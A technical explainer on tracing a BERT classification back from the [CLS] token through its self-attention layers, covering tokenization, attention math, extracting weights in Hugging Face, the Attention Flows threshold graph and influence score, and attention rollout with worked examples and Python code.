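# Tracing a BERT classification back from the [CLS] token through its self-attention layers

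## How BERT turns input words into a classification

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. People mostly use it to classify text rather than generate it, for example to decide whether a review is favourable, whether a comment breaks a site's rules, or whether one sentence follows from another. For these tasks, the software puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of the text, and a small classifier takes the last layer's vector at that position as its only input.

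A trace of a classification is a set of scores or links that leads from the final [CLS] vector back to the input tokens that shaped it. BERT moves information between tokens through self-attention, which produces a table of weights at every layer showing how much each position drew on each of the others. The obvious way to make a trace is to follow those weights.

BERT is old for its field, but models of its type are still widely used. They are encoders, in which each word can draw on the words on both sides of it. The models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, in which a word can draw only on the words before it. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), which announced a successor called ModernBERT, reported that BERT was downloaded more than 68 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) lists the main uses of encoders as search, classification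 and recognizing names in text, and says they remain in production because they cost little to run and perform well for their size. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends them where the input has a bounded length and the output is a label, a span of text or a search score. The Ettin project supports this advice with a fairly clean comparison. According to *NeoMME* (2026), it trained encoders and decoders with matching shapes, data and recipes, and the encoders did better at classification and retrieval while the decoders did better at generating text. *UltraBERT* (2026) argues that each of the newer encoders is strong at either classification or retrieval, but not both.

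### From text to vectors

Suppose the text is a one-line review: "Johanson's film was not good." A program called a tokenizer first cuts it up. Google's notes on its BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give the steps for the "uncased" version of the model. The tokenizer puts everything in lower case and strips accents, splits off each punctuation mark, and then breaks any word missing from its vocabulary into shorter pieces that the vocabulary does contain. "Johanson's" comes out as four tokens: johan, ##son, an apostrophe, and s. The hash signs mark a piece that continues the one before it. Common words stay whole. With [CLS] at the start and [SEP], the token that ends each segment of text, the review has eleven tokens:

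> [CLS] johan ##son ' s film was not good . [SEP]

A task that compares two texts puts both into one sequence, with a [SEP] after each.

So a trace ends at word pieces, and scoring the whole name requires combining the scores of its pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) does this for the roughly 8% of words in its data that were split. It adds up the attention going to a word's pieces and averages the attention coming from them, which keeps each word's outgoing weights summing to 1.

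Each token now becomes a vector of 768 numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) forms this vector by adding three learned vectors: one for the token itself (from a vocabulary of about 30,000), one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second segment. The original model accepts at most 512 tokens.

[CLS] starts with the same vector for every text because its token, position and segment never vary. Any information about the review in the final [CLS] vector must therefore have come from other positions through attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions.

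### Inside one layer

The vectors pass through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned parameters. BERT-base, the size that most tracing studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The vector at one token position in a given layer is called a hidden state.

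The design of the layer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. Write $x_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$ when it enters the layer. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers in BERT-base:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

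The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, by a dot product, and converts the results into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about .67, .24 and .09. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ because they tend to be large for long vectors, and large scores would put nearly all the weight on one position and make training difficult.

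Finally the head mixes the values in these proportions:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The attention weights of one head form a square table called its attention matrix. Each row holds the weights that one position gives to every position, including itself, and these sum to 1. The review above produces an 11 by 11 matrix in each of the 144 heads, or 17,424 weights in total. No weight is exactly zero, because the exponential of a number is always positive, so every token in the review draws at least a little on every other token in every head.

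The 12 heads of a layer work side by side on the same hidden states, with different learned matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies that by another learned matrix, $W^O$. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, write the same operation as a sum over heads, which is more convenient for tracing:

$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j\, W^{O}_{h}$$

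where $W^O_h$ is the block of $W^O$ that applies to head $h$. In this form, what position $j$ adds to position $i$ through one head is a single term, a weight multiplied by a vector. The attention weight is only the first factor of that term. If the vector is very short, a large weight adds little.

Three more operations complete the layer. A residual connection adds the block's input back to its output, so that the position's own vector carries forward alongside what attention has brought in. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum: it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After that comes a feed-forward block, a small two-step network with its own residual connection and normalisation:

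$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + a_i)$$

$$x_i' = \mathrm{LN}\big(z_i + \mathrm{GELU}(z_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

The first matrix of the feed-forward block expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second reduces it to 768 again. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. Vaswani and colleagues had used ReLU, which has a sharp bend at zero and sets all negative numbers to zero. The vector $x_i'$ is the hidden state that enters the next layer.

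Only attention moves information between positions, which is why people trace through it. The feed-forward block and the normalisation work on each position separately, but they change the information being moved, sometimes heavily, and the attention matrix has no entry for them. It also has no entry for the residual connection, which is the most awkward omission because this connection passes a position's own state upwards however small its attention weight on itself.

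### Training and the final classifier

Google first trained BERT on unlabelled text, about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with two tasks. In one, the training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the other, the model predicted whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text, which was true half the time. This prediction used the final hidden state of [CLS], and the finished model got it right 97% to 98% of the time. BERT was therefore already trained to collect information about the whole input at the [CLS] position before being fine-tuned for a classification task.

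Clark and colleagues found a sign of this when they ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each through BERT-base and measured how widely each row of attention weights spread. In the last layer, the [CLS] rows had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as a row with its weight spread evenly over about 49 tokens. They measured this before any classification training, so it may not hold afterwards. Devlin and colleagues warn that the final [CLS] state is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without further training.

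The further training is fine-tuning. A practitioner takes the pre-trained model, attaches a new output layer, and goes on training with labelled examples of the task. For sentiment, Devlin and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, some 67,000 sentences from film reviews with labels from human annotators. They went through the data three times in batches of 32, and BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on the test set. In their account the new layer is a single matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the probabilities of the classes are

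$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{T})$$

where $C$ is the final hidden state of [CLS]. With two classes, $W$ has only 1,536 numbers. Fine-tuning changes all the other parameters as well, though, including the ones that produce queries and keys. The attention weights for a given sentence therefore differ before and after, and a trace of a classification has to use the fine-tuned model that made it.

The software in common use adds a step before the classifier. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, a pooling layer multiplies the [CLS] state by a learned matrix and applies the tanh function, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. A linear layer then classifies the result. The pooling layer, which the formula in the BERT paper omits, gets its starting parameters from the passage-prediction task. Because it processes only the [CLS] vector, it adds no new route from a word to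 the prediction, but it makes the relation between the [CLS] state and the class scores nonlinear.

For classification, BERT's output layer uses only the final hidden state of the [CLS] position, not those of the word positions. Texts vary in length, and a classifier of this kind needs an input of fixed size. An average of all the final states would also meet that need, but [CLS] has the advantage that it stands for no word, so training can devote its hidden state entirely to the task. Attention in both directions lets that state draw on the whole text. Using only [CLS] is a design choice, and when the task is to tag each word or find the answer to a question in a passage, the output layer uses the final states of the word positions instead.

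### The tracing problem

In *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) described the task as starting from the [CLS] state at the last layer and working backwards through the layers to see how attention formed it. They argued that a single head or layer cannot show this. This limitation depends on which parts of the attention matrices can affect the output.

In layer 12, only the [CLS] row of attention weights in each head affects the prediction, because the classifier doesn't receive the final states that the other rows produce. But the [CLS] row mixes values from every position, and those values are computed from layer 11's hidden states. All the rows of layer 11 therefore affect the prediction, and by the same argument so do all the rows of every layer below it. For a text of 20 tokens, the last layer has 240 relevant weights (12 heads, one row of 20 each), and the eleven layers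 below it have 52,800.

The number of routes through these weights is far larger. A route from one input token to the final [CLS] state has a fixed start and a fixed end. Between them lie the outputs of layers 1 to 11, and at each of these the route can pass through any of the 20 positions. That gives

$$20^{11} \approx 2 \times 10^{14}$$

routes for a single input token. The count covers positions only, and includes routes that stay at the same position for a layer or more. If one also distinguishes which of the 12 heads carried each step, the number rises to about $2 \times 10^{27}$. Nobody can inspect these one at a time. Most of them must carry next to nothing, but which ones matter is not visible from any single matrix, and so every tracing method is some way of adding routes up or throwing most of them away.

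*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) describes ModernBERT, a newer encoder that takes up to 8,192 tokens and alternates layers of full attention with layers of local attention, where a position can attend only to nearby positions. In a long text, local attention removes many of the routes through the layers, but there are still far too many to list.

The Hugging Face library returns the attention matrices of every head and layer, along with the hidden states, if the user asks for them when running the model. The weights are harder to interpret than to obtain, for two reasons. First, the column labelled "good" in a deep layer refers to the hidden state at that position, which by then is a mixture of several words, as Brunner and colleagues point out. Second, the weights themselves depend on the input. Queries and keys are computed from hidden states, so a word can change how much attention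 passes between two other words without contributing much of its own value to either. Tracing the weights backwards treats them as fixed, so it misses this influence.

### A two-layer example

A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare methods by hand. The input sequence is [CLS], "not", "good", [SEP], and the model has two layers with one head each. In each attention matrix, rows represent the tokens that attend and columns represent the tokens that receive attention.

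Layer 1, nearest the input:

| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | .4 | .1 | .1 | .4 |
| **not** | .1 | .5 | .2 | .2 |
| **good** | .1 | .6 | .2 | .1 |
| **[SEP]** | .1 | .1 | .1 | .7 |

Layer 2, nearest the classifier:

| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | .1 | .1 | .5 | .3 |
| **not** | .1 | .4 | .3 | .2 |
| **good** | .2 | .2 | .4 | .2 |
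| **[SEP]** | .1 | .1 | .1 | .7 |

The tables give only attention weights. They omit the value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward blocks, so a method that uses any of these has to add an assumption about it.

The quickest way to read the example is to look only at the [CLS] row of layer 2. In that row, "good" has a weight of .5, [SEP] has .3, and "not" and [CLS] have .1 each. The large weight on [SEP] is realistic, since real BERT heads often put much of their weight on that token even where it makes little difference to the output. If the classifier has labeled this text negative, the weights of the two words look odd, because a person would say that "not" made the text negative, yet it has only a fifth of the weight of "good".

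The .5, however, is the weight on the hidden state at the position of "good" after layer 1. The third row of layer 1 shows that attention formed this state with a weight of .6 on "not" and only .2 on "good". The word "not" can reach the final [CLS] state by four routes, one through each position at the output of layer 1. Reading only the last layer's weights ignores where those routes began, so it can't show whether "not" mattered more than its .1 suggests, or by how much.

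## Following the strongest attention links back from [CLS]

In the two-layer example, the strongest links lead from [CLS] to "good" and from there to "not", where the walk ends because layer 1 takes its input directly from the tokens. In BERT-base, the same walk passes through twelve layers with twelve heads each. DeRose and colleagues built their visualization tool, Attention Flows, around this walk. Its result depends a good deal on how one extracts the weights and combines the heads, and on how large a weight must be to count as a link.

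### Getting the weights out of the model

Setting `output_attentions=True` makes the Hugging Face library return the attention weights. According to its BERT documentation (version 5.14, August 2026), the result is one array per layer, with one axis for the text, one for the head and two for the tokens. The values are the weights after the softmax.

Whether they arrive depends on which attention code the model runs. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention builds the full attention matrix in memory, which slows the model down, and that optimised versions rearrange the arithmetic to avoid this. The library's default is one of the optimised versions, a PyTorch function known as SDPA. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* lists a single return value for it, the mixed value vectors, so the weights never leave the function. The remedy is to ask for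 the plain implementation, which the library calls "eager":

```python
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    path, attn_implementation="eager")
model.eval()

batch = tokenizer(texts, padding=True, truncation=True, return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**batch, output_attentions=True)

A = torch.stack(out.attentions)   # layer, text, head, attending, attended
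```

After this, `A[11, 0, :, 0, :]` holds the last layer's [CLS] rows for the first text, one row per head. Python indexing starts at 0, so index 11 means layer 12. The list of hidden states has thirteen entries because it starts with the embeddings. The weights at index 11 therefore mix the hidden states at index 11, which are the output of layer 11.

Older scripts often lack the "eager" setting because they did not need it. *Add support for sdpa*, the code change that brought SDPA to BERT, documented a warning and an automatic switch to the eager code whenever a user asked for attentions. It is safer not to rely on that switch, because an output the model has not returned reads as `None`, according to Hugging Face's page on model outputs. Users of ViT, the library's image classifier, have received a list of twelve empty entries instead of weights. It is also best to take the prediction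 and the weights from the same run, since PyTorch warns that different attention code can give slightly different outputs.

Dropout is the next thing to check. During training, BERT's default settings zero each attention weight with a probability of 0.1 and scale up the rest, so a weight of 0.5 appears as either 0 or about 0.56. Dropout elsewhere in the network also changes the queries and keys. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off, but this is easy to forget in a script that traces a model right after fine-tuning it. Code that calls PyTorch's own attention function also has to set the dropout probability to 0 for evaluation, because the function applies whatever probability it is given, even in evaluation mode.

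When several texts go through the model together, the tokenizer fills out the shorter ones with [PAD] tokens and produces a mask, with 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. The eager code converts the mask's zeros into very large negative numbers and adds them to the attention scores before the softmax, which brings the weights on [PAD] down to zero. If the caller doesn't pass the mask, [PAD] receives attention weight in every row like any other token. Hugging Face also warns against using 1 and 0 as floating-point values in a custom four-dimensional mask, because the code then adds 1 to some scores and 0 to the rest, and masks nothing. Even with a correct mask, the rows at [PAD] positions contain weights. A trace from [CLS] never reaches these rows, but an average over all rows would include them.

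Of the last two axes, the first is the attending position and the second is the attended position, as in PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*. They have the same length, so swapping them raises no error. To check the order, one can sum the weights along the last axis, which should give 1 everywhere. In the example, the [CLS] row of layer 2 sums to 1, while the [CLS] column sums to .5. Reading down the column would show which tokens attended to [CLS], and in the last layer nearly all of those weights have no effect on the prediction. The same sum can also be used to detect dropout left on.

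The review of Johanson's film has eleven tokens, and joining the four pieces of "Johanson's" reduces each 11 by 11 matrix to 8 by 8. Clark and colleagues' rule for joining pieces works here too, but the links can depend on whether one applies the threshold before or after joining. Suppose "film" gives .1 to "johan" and .1 to "##son", and the threshold is .15. Neither piece gets a link on its own, but the joined word does, because it receives their sum, .2. Joining first therefore makes it easier for long, rare words to enter the trace. DeRose and colleagues avoid the issue by treating every piece as a separate token. One can still join pieces at the end of such a trace by counting a word as reached if any of its pieces is.

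### Combining twelve heads

Each layer has twelve attention matrices, so tracing back from [CLS] requires deciding which to follow. One option is to keep them separate. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool that shows every head in every layer on one screen, with a closer view of how individual neurons produce the weights. This preserves each head's weights, but for BERT-base the reader has to connect one layer with the next by eye across 144 panels.

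Averaging the heads gives one matrix per layer, whose rows still sum to 1. This is a common choice, sometimes made by accident because PyTorch's built-in attention layer averages the weights it returns unless the caller sets `average_attn_weights=False`. By default, DeRose and colleagues instead count a link between two tokens if at least one head has a weight above the threshold.

The two rules can disagree about which link is stronger. Take one link where a single head has a weight of .6 and the other eleven have .02 each, and another where all twelve heads have .08:

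| | Average | Largest head | Square root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One head at .6, eleven at .02** | .068 | .60 | .60 |
| **All twelve at .08** | .080 | .08 | .28 |

With a threshold of .07, averaging keeps only the evenly shared link, while the any-head rule keeps both. At .1, averaging keeps neither, and the any-head rule keeps only the one with the specialised head. For any threshold τ, the any-head rule keeps every link that averaging keeps, because an average above τ needs at least one head above τ. The any-head rule usually keeps many more links.

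The last column in the table is a compromise from a tutorial for Captum, a library of interpretability tools for PyTorch. It depends most on the largest head but also rises when many heads agree. Its rows no longer sum to 1, so a threshold chosen for ordinary weights does not apply. When the tutorial used it on a BERT-base model fine-tuned to answer questions, the strong weights lay mostly on the diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, and on [SEP] and [CLS]. The tutorial concludes that attention scores are not trustworthy measures of importance. A thresholded trace will therefore often include [SEP], which needs only a large weight on itself to remain in the trace through all the lower layers.

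At least one fairly large study has tested averaging with people, though only for the last layer. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) averaged the last-layer [CLS] rows of DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, over the heads to get a score they call CLS-A. One hundred employees of a data science consultancy each sorted 100 texts into two classes, with words shaded blue according to CLS-A, one of two standard attribution methods (LIME and SHAP), or random numbers. Fifty judged whether film reviews were positive, and two groups of 25 judged genre, one telling horror from comedy and the other action from drama.

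| | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviews: seconds** | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| **Reviews: % correct** | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| **Horror or comedy: seconds** | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| **Horror or comedy: % correct** | 80.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| **Action or drama: seconds** | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| **Action or drama: % correct** | 85.9 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

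CLS-A did about as well as the other two methods, which take far more computation. But random shading came close too, and in the horror and comedy task people were faster with it than with CLS-A. The experiment also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, and it measured whether the shaded words helped a person reach the right label, which words can do even if the model didn't rely on them. In the two-layer example, a score of this kind would shade "good" most heavily and leave "not" almost white.

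Averaging the heads gives one matrix per layer with rows that sum to 1, which is needed to multiply matrices across layers. The any-head rule is better for finding a specialised head that an average would hide. Both methods treat a weight of .2 the same in every head, although heads differ in how much they add to the hidden state.

### The procedure

DeRose and colleagues build an attention graph, a network whose nodes are token positions at each layer and whose links are attention weights above a threshold τ. For head $j$ of layer $l$, position $a$ has a link to position $b$ if

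$$A^l_j(a,b) > \tau$$

The construction runs backwards from the classifier:

1. Start with one node, [CLS] at the output of layer 12.
2. Look at the [CLS] row in each of layer 12's heads, and link [CLS] to every token that has a weight above τ in at least one of them.
3. Make those tokens the nodes of the layer before, and look up their rows in layer 11.
4. Repeat until layer 1 has been processed. Its links end at the input tokens.

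The user can change τ while viewing the result, and the paper gives no default. The user can also restrict a step to one head, or pick two tokens in distant layers and see every node on the paths between them. On screen, [CLS] is in the centre, and each earlier layer is a ring around it.

DeRose and colleagues offer rules for reading the graph. If no path connects two tokens, the earlier one is unlikely to have influenced the later one. A single path over many layers suggests little influence, while several paths are strong evidence of influence. These are reasonable first guesses, but they depend on τ, because a low enough τ creates a path between any two tokens in the text.

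### The example at three thresholds

With the example's single head, the combination rule makes no difference and only the threshold matters.

At τ = .35, only one weight in the [CLS] row of layer 2 is large enough to follow, the .5 on "good". The row for "good" in layer 1 also has only one, the .6 on "not", so the trace ends at "not" alone.

At τ = .25, the trace also follows the link to [SEP], which has an attention weight of .3. In layer 1, [SEP] attends to itself with weight .7, so the trace now ends at "not" and [SEP].

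At τ = .15, layer 2 adds no new links, because its remaining weights are both .1. But in layer 1, the .2 weight from "good" to itself is now above the threshold, and the trace ends at "not", "good" and [SEP].

| τ | Links in layer 2 | Links in layer 1 | Input tokens reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **.35** | [CLS] to good | good to not | not |
| **.25** | [CLS] to good, [SEP] | good to not; [SEP] to [SEP] | not, [SEP] |
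| **.15** | [CLS] to good, [SEP] | good to not, good; [SEP] to [SEP] | not, good, [SEP] |

The trace is empty when τ is .5 or above and contains every token when τ is below .1. A token enters once τ falls below the weakest link on its best route: .5 for "not", .3 for [SEP], .2 for "good" and .1 for [CLS]. Listing these thresholds is more informative than any single trace, and the result doesn't depend on a choice of τ.

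Following the strongest links improves on reading the last layer alone. The word "not" had only .1 there, and it is now the first token to enter. But of the four routes from "not" to the final [CLS] state, all three thresholds keep only the one through "good". Each of the other three includes a link of .1, and the method never adds these routes up, so it can't show whether they matter together.

In a real model, many more links are weak. The weights in a row sum to 1, so fewer than 1/τ of them can exceed τ. At τ = .15, at most six links per row remain in each head, however long the text, and a head that spreads its attention widely may have none. Clark and colleagues found that the average last-layer [CLS] row was as spread out as one with equal weights on 49 tokens, or about .02 each. Any of the thresholds above would remove every link in such an equal-weight row, although the head would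 still mix 49 value vectors into the [CLS] state. The same τ also removes more from long texts than from short ones, and more from layers with diffuse attention than from layers with sharp attention.

The graph also ignores the residual connection. At τ = .35 the trace passes through the position of "good" but leaves out the word itself, because the attention weight from "good" to itself is only .2. The residual connection still carries the vector for "good" forward, so the state that [CLS] attends to at this position contains "good" directly, and a trace that ends at "not" alone is misleading. The residual connection also carries the [CLS] state of layer 1 to layer 2, though the graph has no link for this at any threshold of .1 or more. Other methods represent the residual connection by adding a link from each position to itself.

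Finally, the set of tokens tends to widen with each step back because every node adds its own links, which can come from any of twelve rows under the any-head rule. DeRose and colleagues report that the last-layer [CLS] usually depends on relatively few tokens, and that each earlier layer adds at most 5 to 10 more. That growth is manageable on a screen, but a trace that gains five tokens per layer covers a 20-token sentence after four layers, so tracing through the remaining eight does little to show which tokens matter. Raising τ slows the growth but may cut the trace off at the top, where the [CLS] rows may already be diffuse.

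### The influence score

Because a graph with hundreds of links is hard to take in, DeRose and colleagues also compute a score for each token. For the last layer they count how many heads link [CLS] to the token $w$. For an earlier layer $l$, they count the heads that link to $w$ from each token $w'$ already in the graph, and add these up:

$$c_l(w) = \sum_{w' \in W_{l+1}} c_l(w, w')$$

where $W_{l+1}$ is the set of tokens the trace has reached from above. The influence score from layer $l$ to the last layer $L$ is then

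$$I_l(w) = \frac{c_L(w) + \alpha\, c_{L-1}(w) + \alpha^2 c_{L-2}(w) + \cdots + \alpha^{L-l} c_l(w)}{L-l+1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

This is an average over layers in which each layer counts half as much as the layer above it. A link in layer 12 has a factor of 1, one in layer 11 has .5, and one in layer 1 has about .0005. DeRose and colleagues justify the decay by arguing that early-layer states probably matter less to the classification than late-layer ones. They found that other values of α did not change how the models compared. For display, they round the score up to a whole number and cap it at 5, because tokens such as punctuation can have links with very many others.

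The example has two layers, so the score from layer 1 is half of the layer 2 count plus a quarter of the layer 1 count:

| τ | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **.35** | 0 | .25 | .50 | 0 |
| **.25** | 0 | .25 | .50 | .75 |
| **.15** | 0 | .25 | .75 | .75 |
| **.05** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At .35 the graph ends at "not" alone, but "good" scores twice as high because the score follows positions. It credits "good" with the link from [CLS] in layer 2, even though attention had filled that position mainly from "not". The decay then halves the credit that "not" gets for the link in layer 1. This brings back part of the problem that tracing was meant to solve, so the graph is a better guide to which input words the trace reached. The score also ignores the size of links, so all tokens score the same once every link passes the threshold, as the last row shows.

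### What Attention Flows showed about fine-tuning

DeRose and colleagues used the tool mainly to compare the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same text. Attention was a practical choice for this comparison because gradient-based methods need a trained classifier on top of [CLS], and the pre-trained model has none for the task.

The experiments used the uncased BERT-base and three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In each task, the model reads two sentences and answers a yes-or-no question about them. In RTE, the question is whether the second sentence follows from the first. In QNLI, it is whether the second contains the answer to a question in the first, and in MRPC, whether the two mean the same. The fine-tuned models reached 68.6% accuracy on RTE, 91% on QNLI and 86.5% on MRPC. The tool colours a link's head turquoise if only the pre-trained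 model has it and purple if only the fine-tuned model does.

In one RTE pair, the first sentence says that Hepburn's family will receive the proceeds of a sale, and the second says that the proceeds go to the family. The user selects "receive" in an early layer and "go" in the second-to-last layer, then inspects the attention path between them. In the fine-tuned model, the path crosses from the first sentence to the matching phrase in the second, then passes through "family" and "hepburn" before reaching "go". In another pair, about Doha and Qatar, only the fine-tuned model attends to "capital city", the phrase that determines the label. Across these and other RTE examples, DeRose and colleagues saw the pre-trained model concentrate on nouns and the fine-tuned model on the verbs, prepositions and possessives that relate them.

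For QNLI, question words seemed to link the two sentences. The answer "more than 50%" depended on "what" in the layer before and on the rest of the question in the layer before that. In another pair, "1950s" depended on "what year". The pre-trained model made no such connection to the answer. For MRPC pairs that were not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attended to phrases that differed between the sentences, such as "looking to" in one and "solid chance to" in the other. The pre-trained [CLS] attended more to what the sentences shared, including the name of a racehorse, Funny Cide. DeRose and colleagues took this as a sign that states in deep layers still keep the identity of their words, which other researchers dispute.

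They then asked ten people to try the tool on sentences from the three tasks and fill in a survey. Three were academic researchers in language processing, who liked the tool overall. One of them understood the display without reading the instructions, but another found the central view rather complex. The other seven were crowdworkers who reported an undergraduate education in computer science. All seven found that the fine-tuned model attended better to details relevant to the task. Two needed some time to get used to the tool, and others could not see what some of the controls were for.

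This feedback is useful for judging the interface, but it is weak evidence about the models, because the participants evidently knew which model was which and would have expected the fine-tuned one to look more sensible. The use cases are also weak evidence. DeRose and colleagues chose a handful of sentence pairs, and within each pair someone chose which tokens to select and could adjust τ, so it is not hard to find a path that makes sense. They acknowledge that the tool has no good way to select or summarise examples from a whole dataset. They also don't compare traces of correct and incorrect predictions, which would have been interesting for RTE, where the model gets almost a third of cases wrong.

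The comparison between models is more reliable than any single trace. Both models have the same structure and read the same text, so a difference in their attention weights must come from fine-tuning. However, the threshold can exaggerate a small difference. At τ = .15, a weight that rises from .14 to .16 counts as a new link, just like one that rises from .01 to .6.

For QNLI, DeRose and colleagues argue that the model is not merely using irrelevant details, because it learns to attend to the answer span even though the task doesn't strictly require finding it. That doesn't follow from the attention alone, since the model could attend to "1950s" and still decide by how many words the two sentences share. A deletion test, which removes or replaces the answer and measures the change in the prediction, could have distinguished these cases, but they did not run one. They also acknowledge that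 they considered only the attention matrices, so a link with a weight of .6 counts in full even where the value vector behind it is close to zero.

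## Multiplying attention through all the layers

Attention rollout keeps the weak links that a thresholded trace drops, and it includes the residual connection, which a thresholded trace leaves out. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* as a way to trace a hidden state back to the input using only attention weights. It needs no threshold and gives every input token a score, with the scores adding up to 1. But the user has to assume how much of each hidden state comes through the residual connection. In the two-layer example, that assumption decides whether "not" or "good" scores higher.

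### Building the product

The method starts by averaging the heads, which leaves one attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. Abnar and Zuidema then simplify the layer drastically. If $V$ is a table with one hidden state per row, they take attention and the residual connection together to produce

$$V' = AV + V = (A + I)\,V$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The rows of $A + I$ sum to 2, so they halve everything:

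$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

This formula leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation and the feed-forward block. It also assumes that a position's own state and the mixture from attention count equally, which BERT's design doesn't guarantee. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) writes rollout with $I + A$ and no halving. Over twelve layers that makes every score $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times larger, but the proportions stay the same.

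The last step is to multiply the matrices, from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = \hat A^{(12)} \hat A^{(11)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ is the trace, and its entries are the tokens' rollout scores. Each score is the probability that a random walk ends at that token. The walk starts at [CLS] above layer 12 and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer it stays at its position with probability .5, and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights.

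### The example, route by route

Adding the residual term to the example changes the [CLS] row of layer 2 from .1, .1, .5, .3 to .55, .05, .25, .15. Layer 1 becomes:

| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | .70 | .05 | .05 | .20 |
| **not** | .05 | .75 | .10 | .10 |
| **good** | .05 | .30 | .60 | .05 |
| **[SEP]** | .05 | .05 | .05 | .85 |

Matrix multiplication computes the score of "not" by multiplying [CLS]'s weight on each position in layer 2 by that position's weight on "not" in layer 1, then adding the products. Each product corresponds to one route from [CLS] to "not". The table below lists all sixteen routes from [CLS] to the input, and its last row gives the rollout scores.

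| Position between the layers | to [CLS] | to not | to good | to [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** (.55) | .3850 | .0275 | .0275 | .1100 |
| **not** (.05) | .0025 | .0375 | .0050 | .0050 |
| **good** (.25) | .0125 | .0750 | .1500 | .0125 |
| **[SEP]** (.15) | .0075 | .0075 | .0075 | .1275 |
| **Sum** | .4075 | .1475 | .1900 | .2550 |

The strongest-link trace kept only the route to "not" that goes through "good". In rollout, that route supplies .075, about half of the score for "not", and the three weak routes supply the rest. The last layer alone gave "good" five times the weight of "not", and rollout reduces this to about 1.3 times.

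[CLS] itself has the highest score, and .25 of it comes from the residual connection in both layers. Since [CLS] starts with the same vector in every text, this part of the trace can't explain why two reviews got different labels. If we leave out [CLS] and [SEP] and rescale the rest, "good" gets .56 and "not" gets .44.

Each additional multiplication extends all the existing routes by one layer and merges those that arrive at the same position, so the product covers the $20^{11}$ routes from each token of a 20-token text without listing them. Averaging the heads first doesn't lose any routes either, because the product of the averages equals the average of the products over every possible choice of one head per layer. Every combination of heads therefore counts equally.

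### Cost, and the order of multiplication

Abnar and Zuidema give the cost as $O(d \cdot n^2)$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. One can achieve this by carrying only the [CLS] row down through the layers. With `A` as the stack of attention weights from the earlier code, this is:

```python
M = A[:, 0].mean(dim=1)      # average the heads: layer, attending, attended
r = 0.5                      # residual share
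v = torch.zeros(M.shape[-1])
v[0] = 1.0                   # start at [CLS]
for layer in M.flip(0):      # layer 12 first, layer 1 last
    v = r * v + (1 - r) * (v @ layer)
```

For a text of 512 tokens, the loop needs about 3 million multiplications. Computing the whole matrix $R$ needs about 1.5 billion. This is still quick on modern hardware, but the whole matrix is only useful for tracing from other positions.

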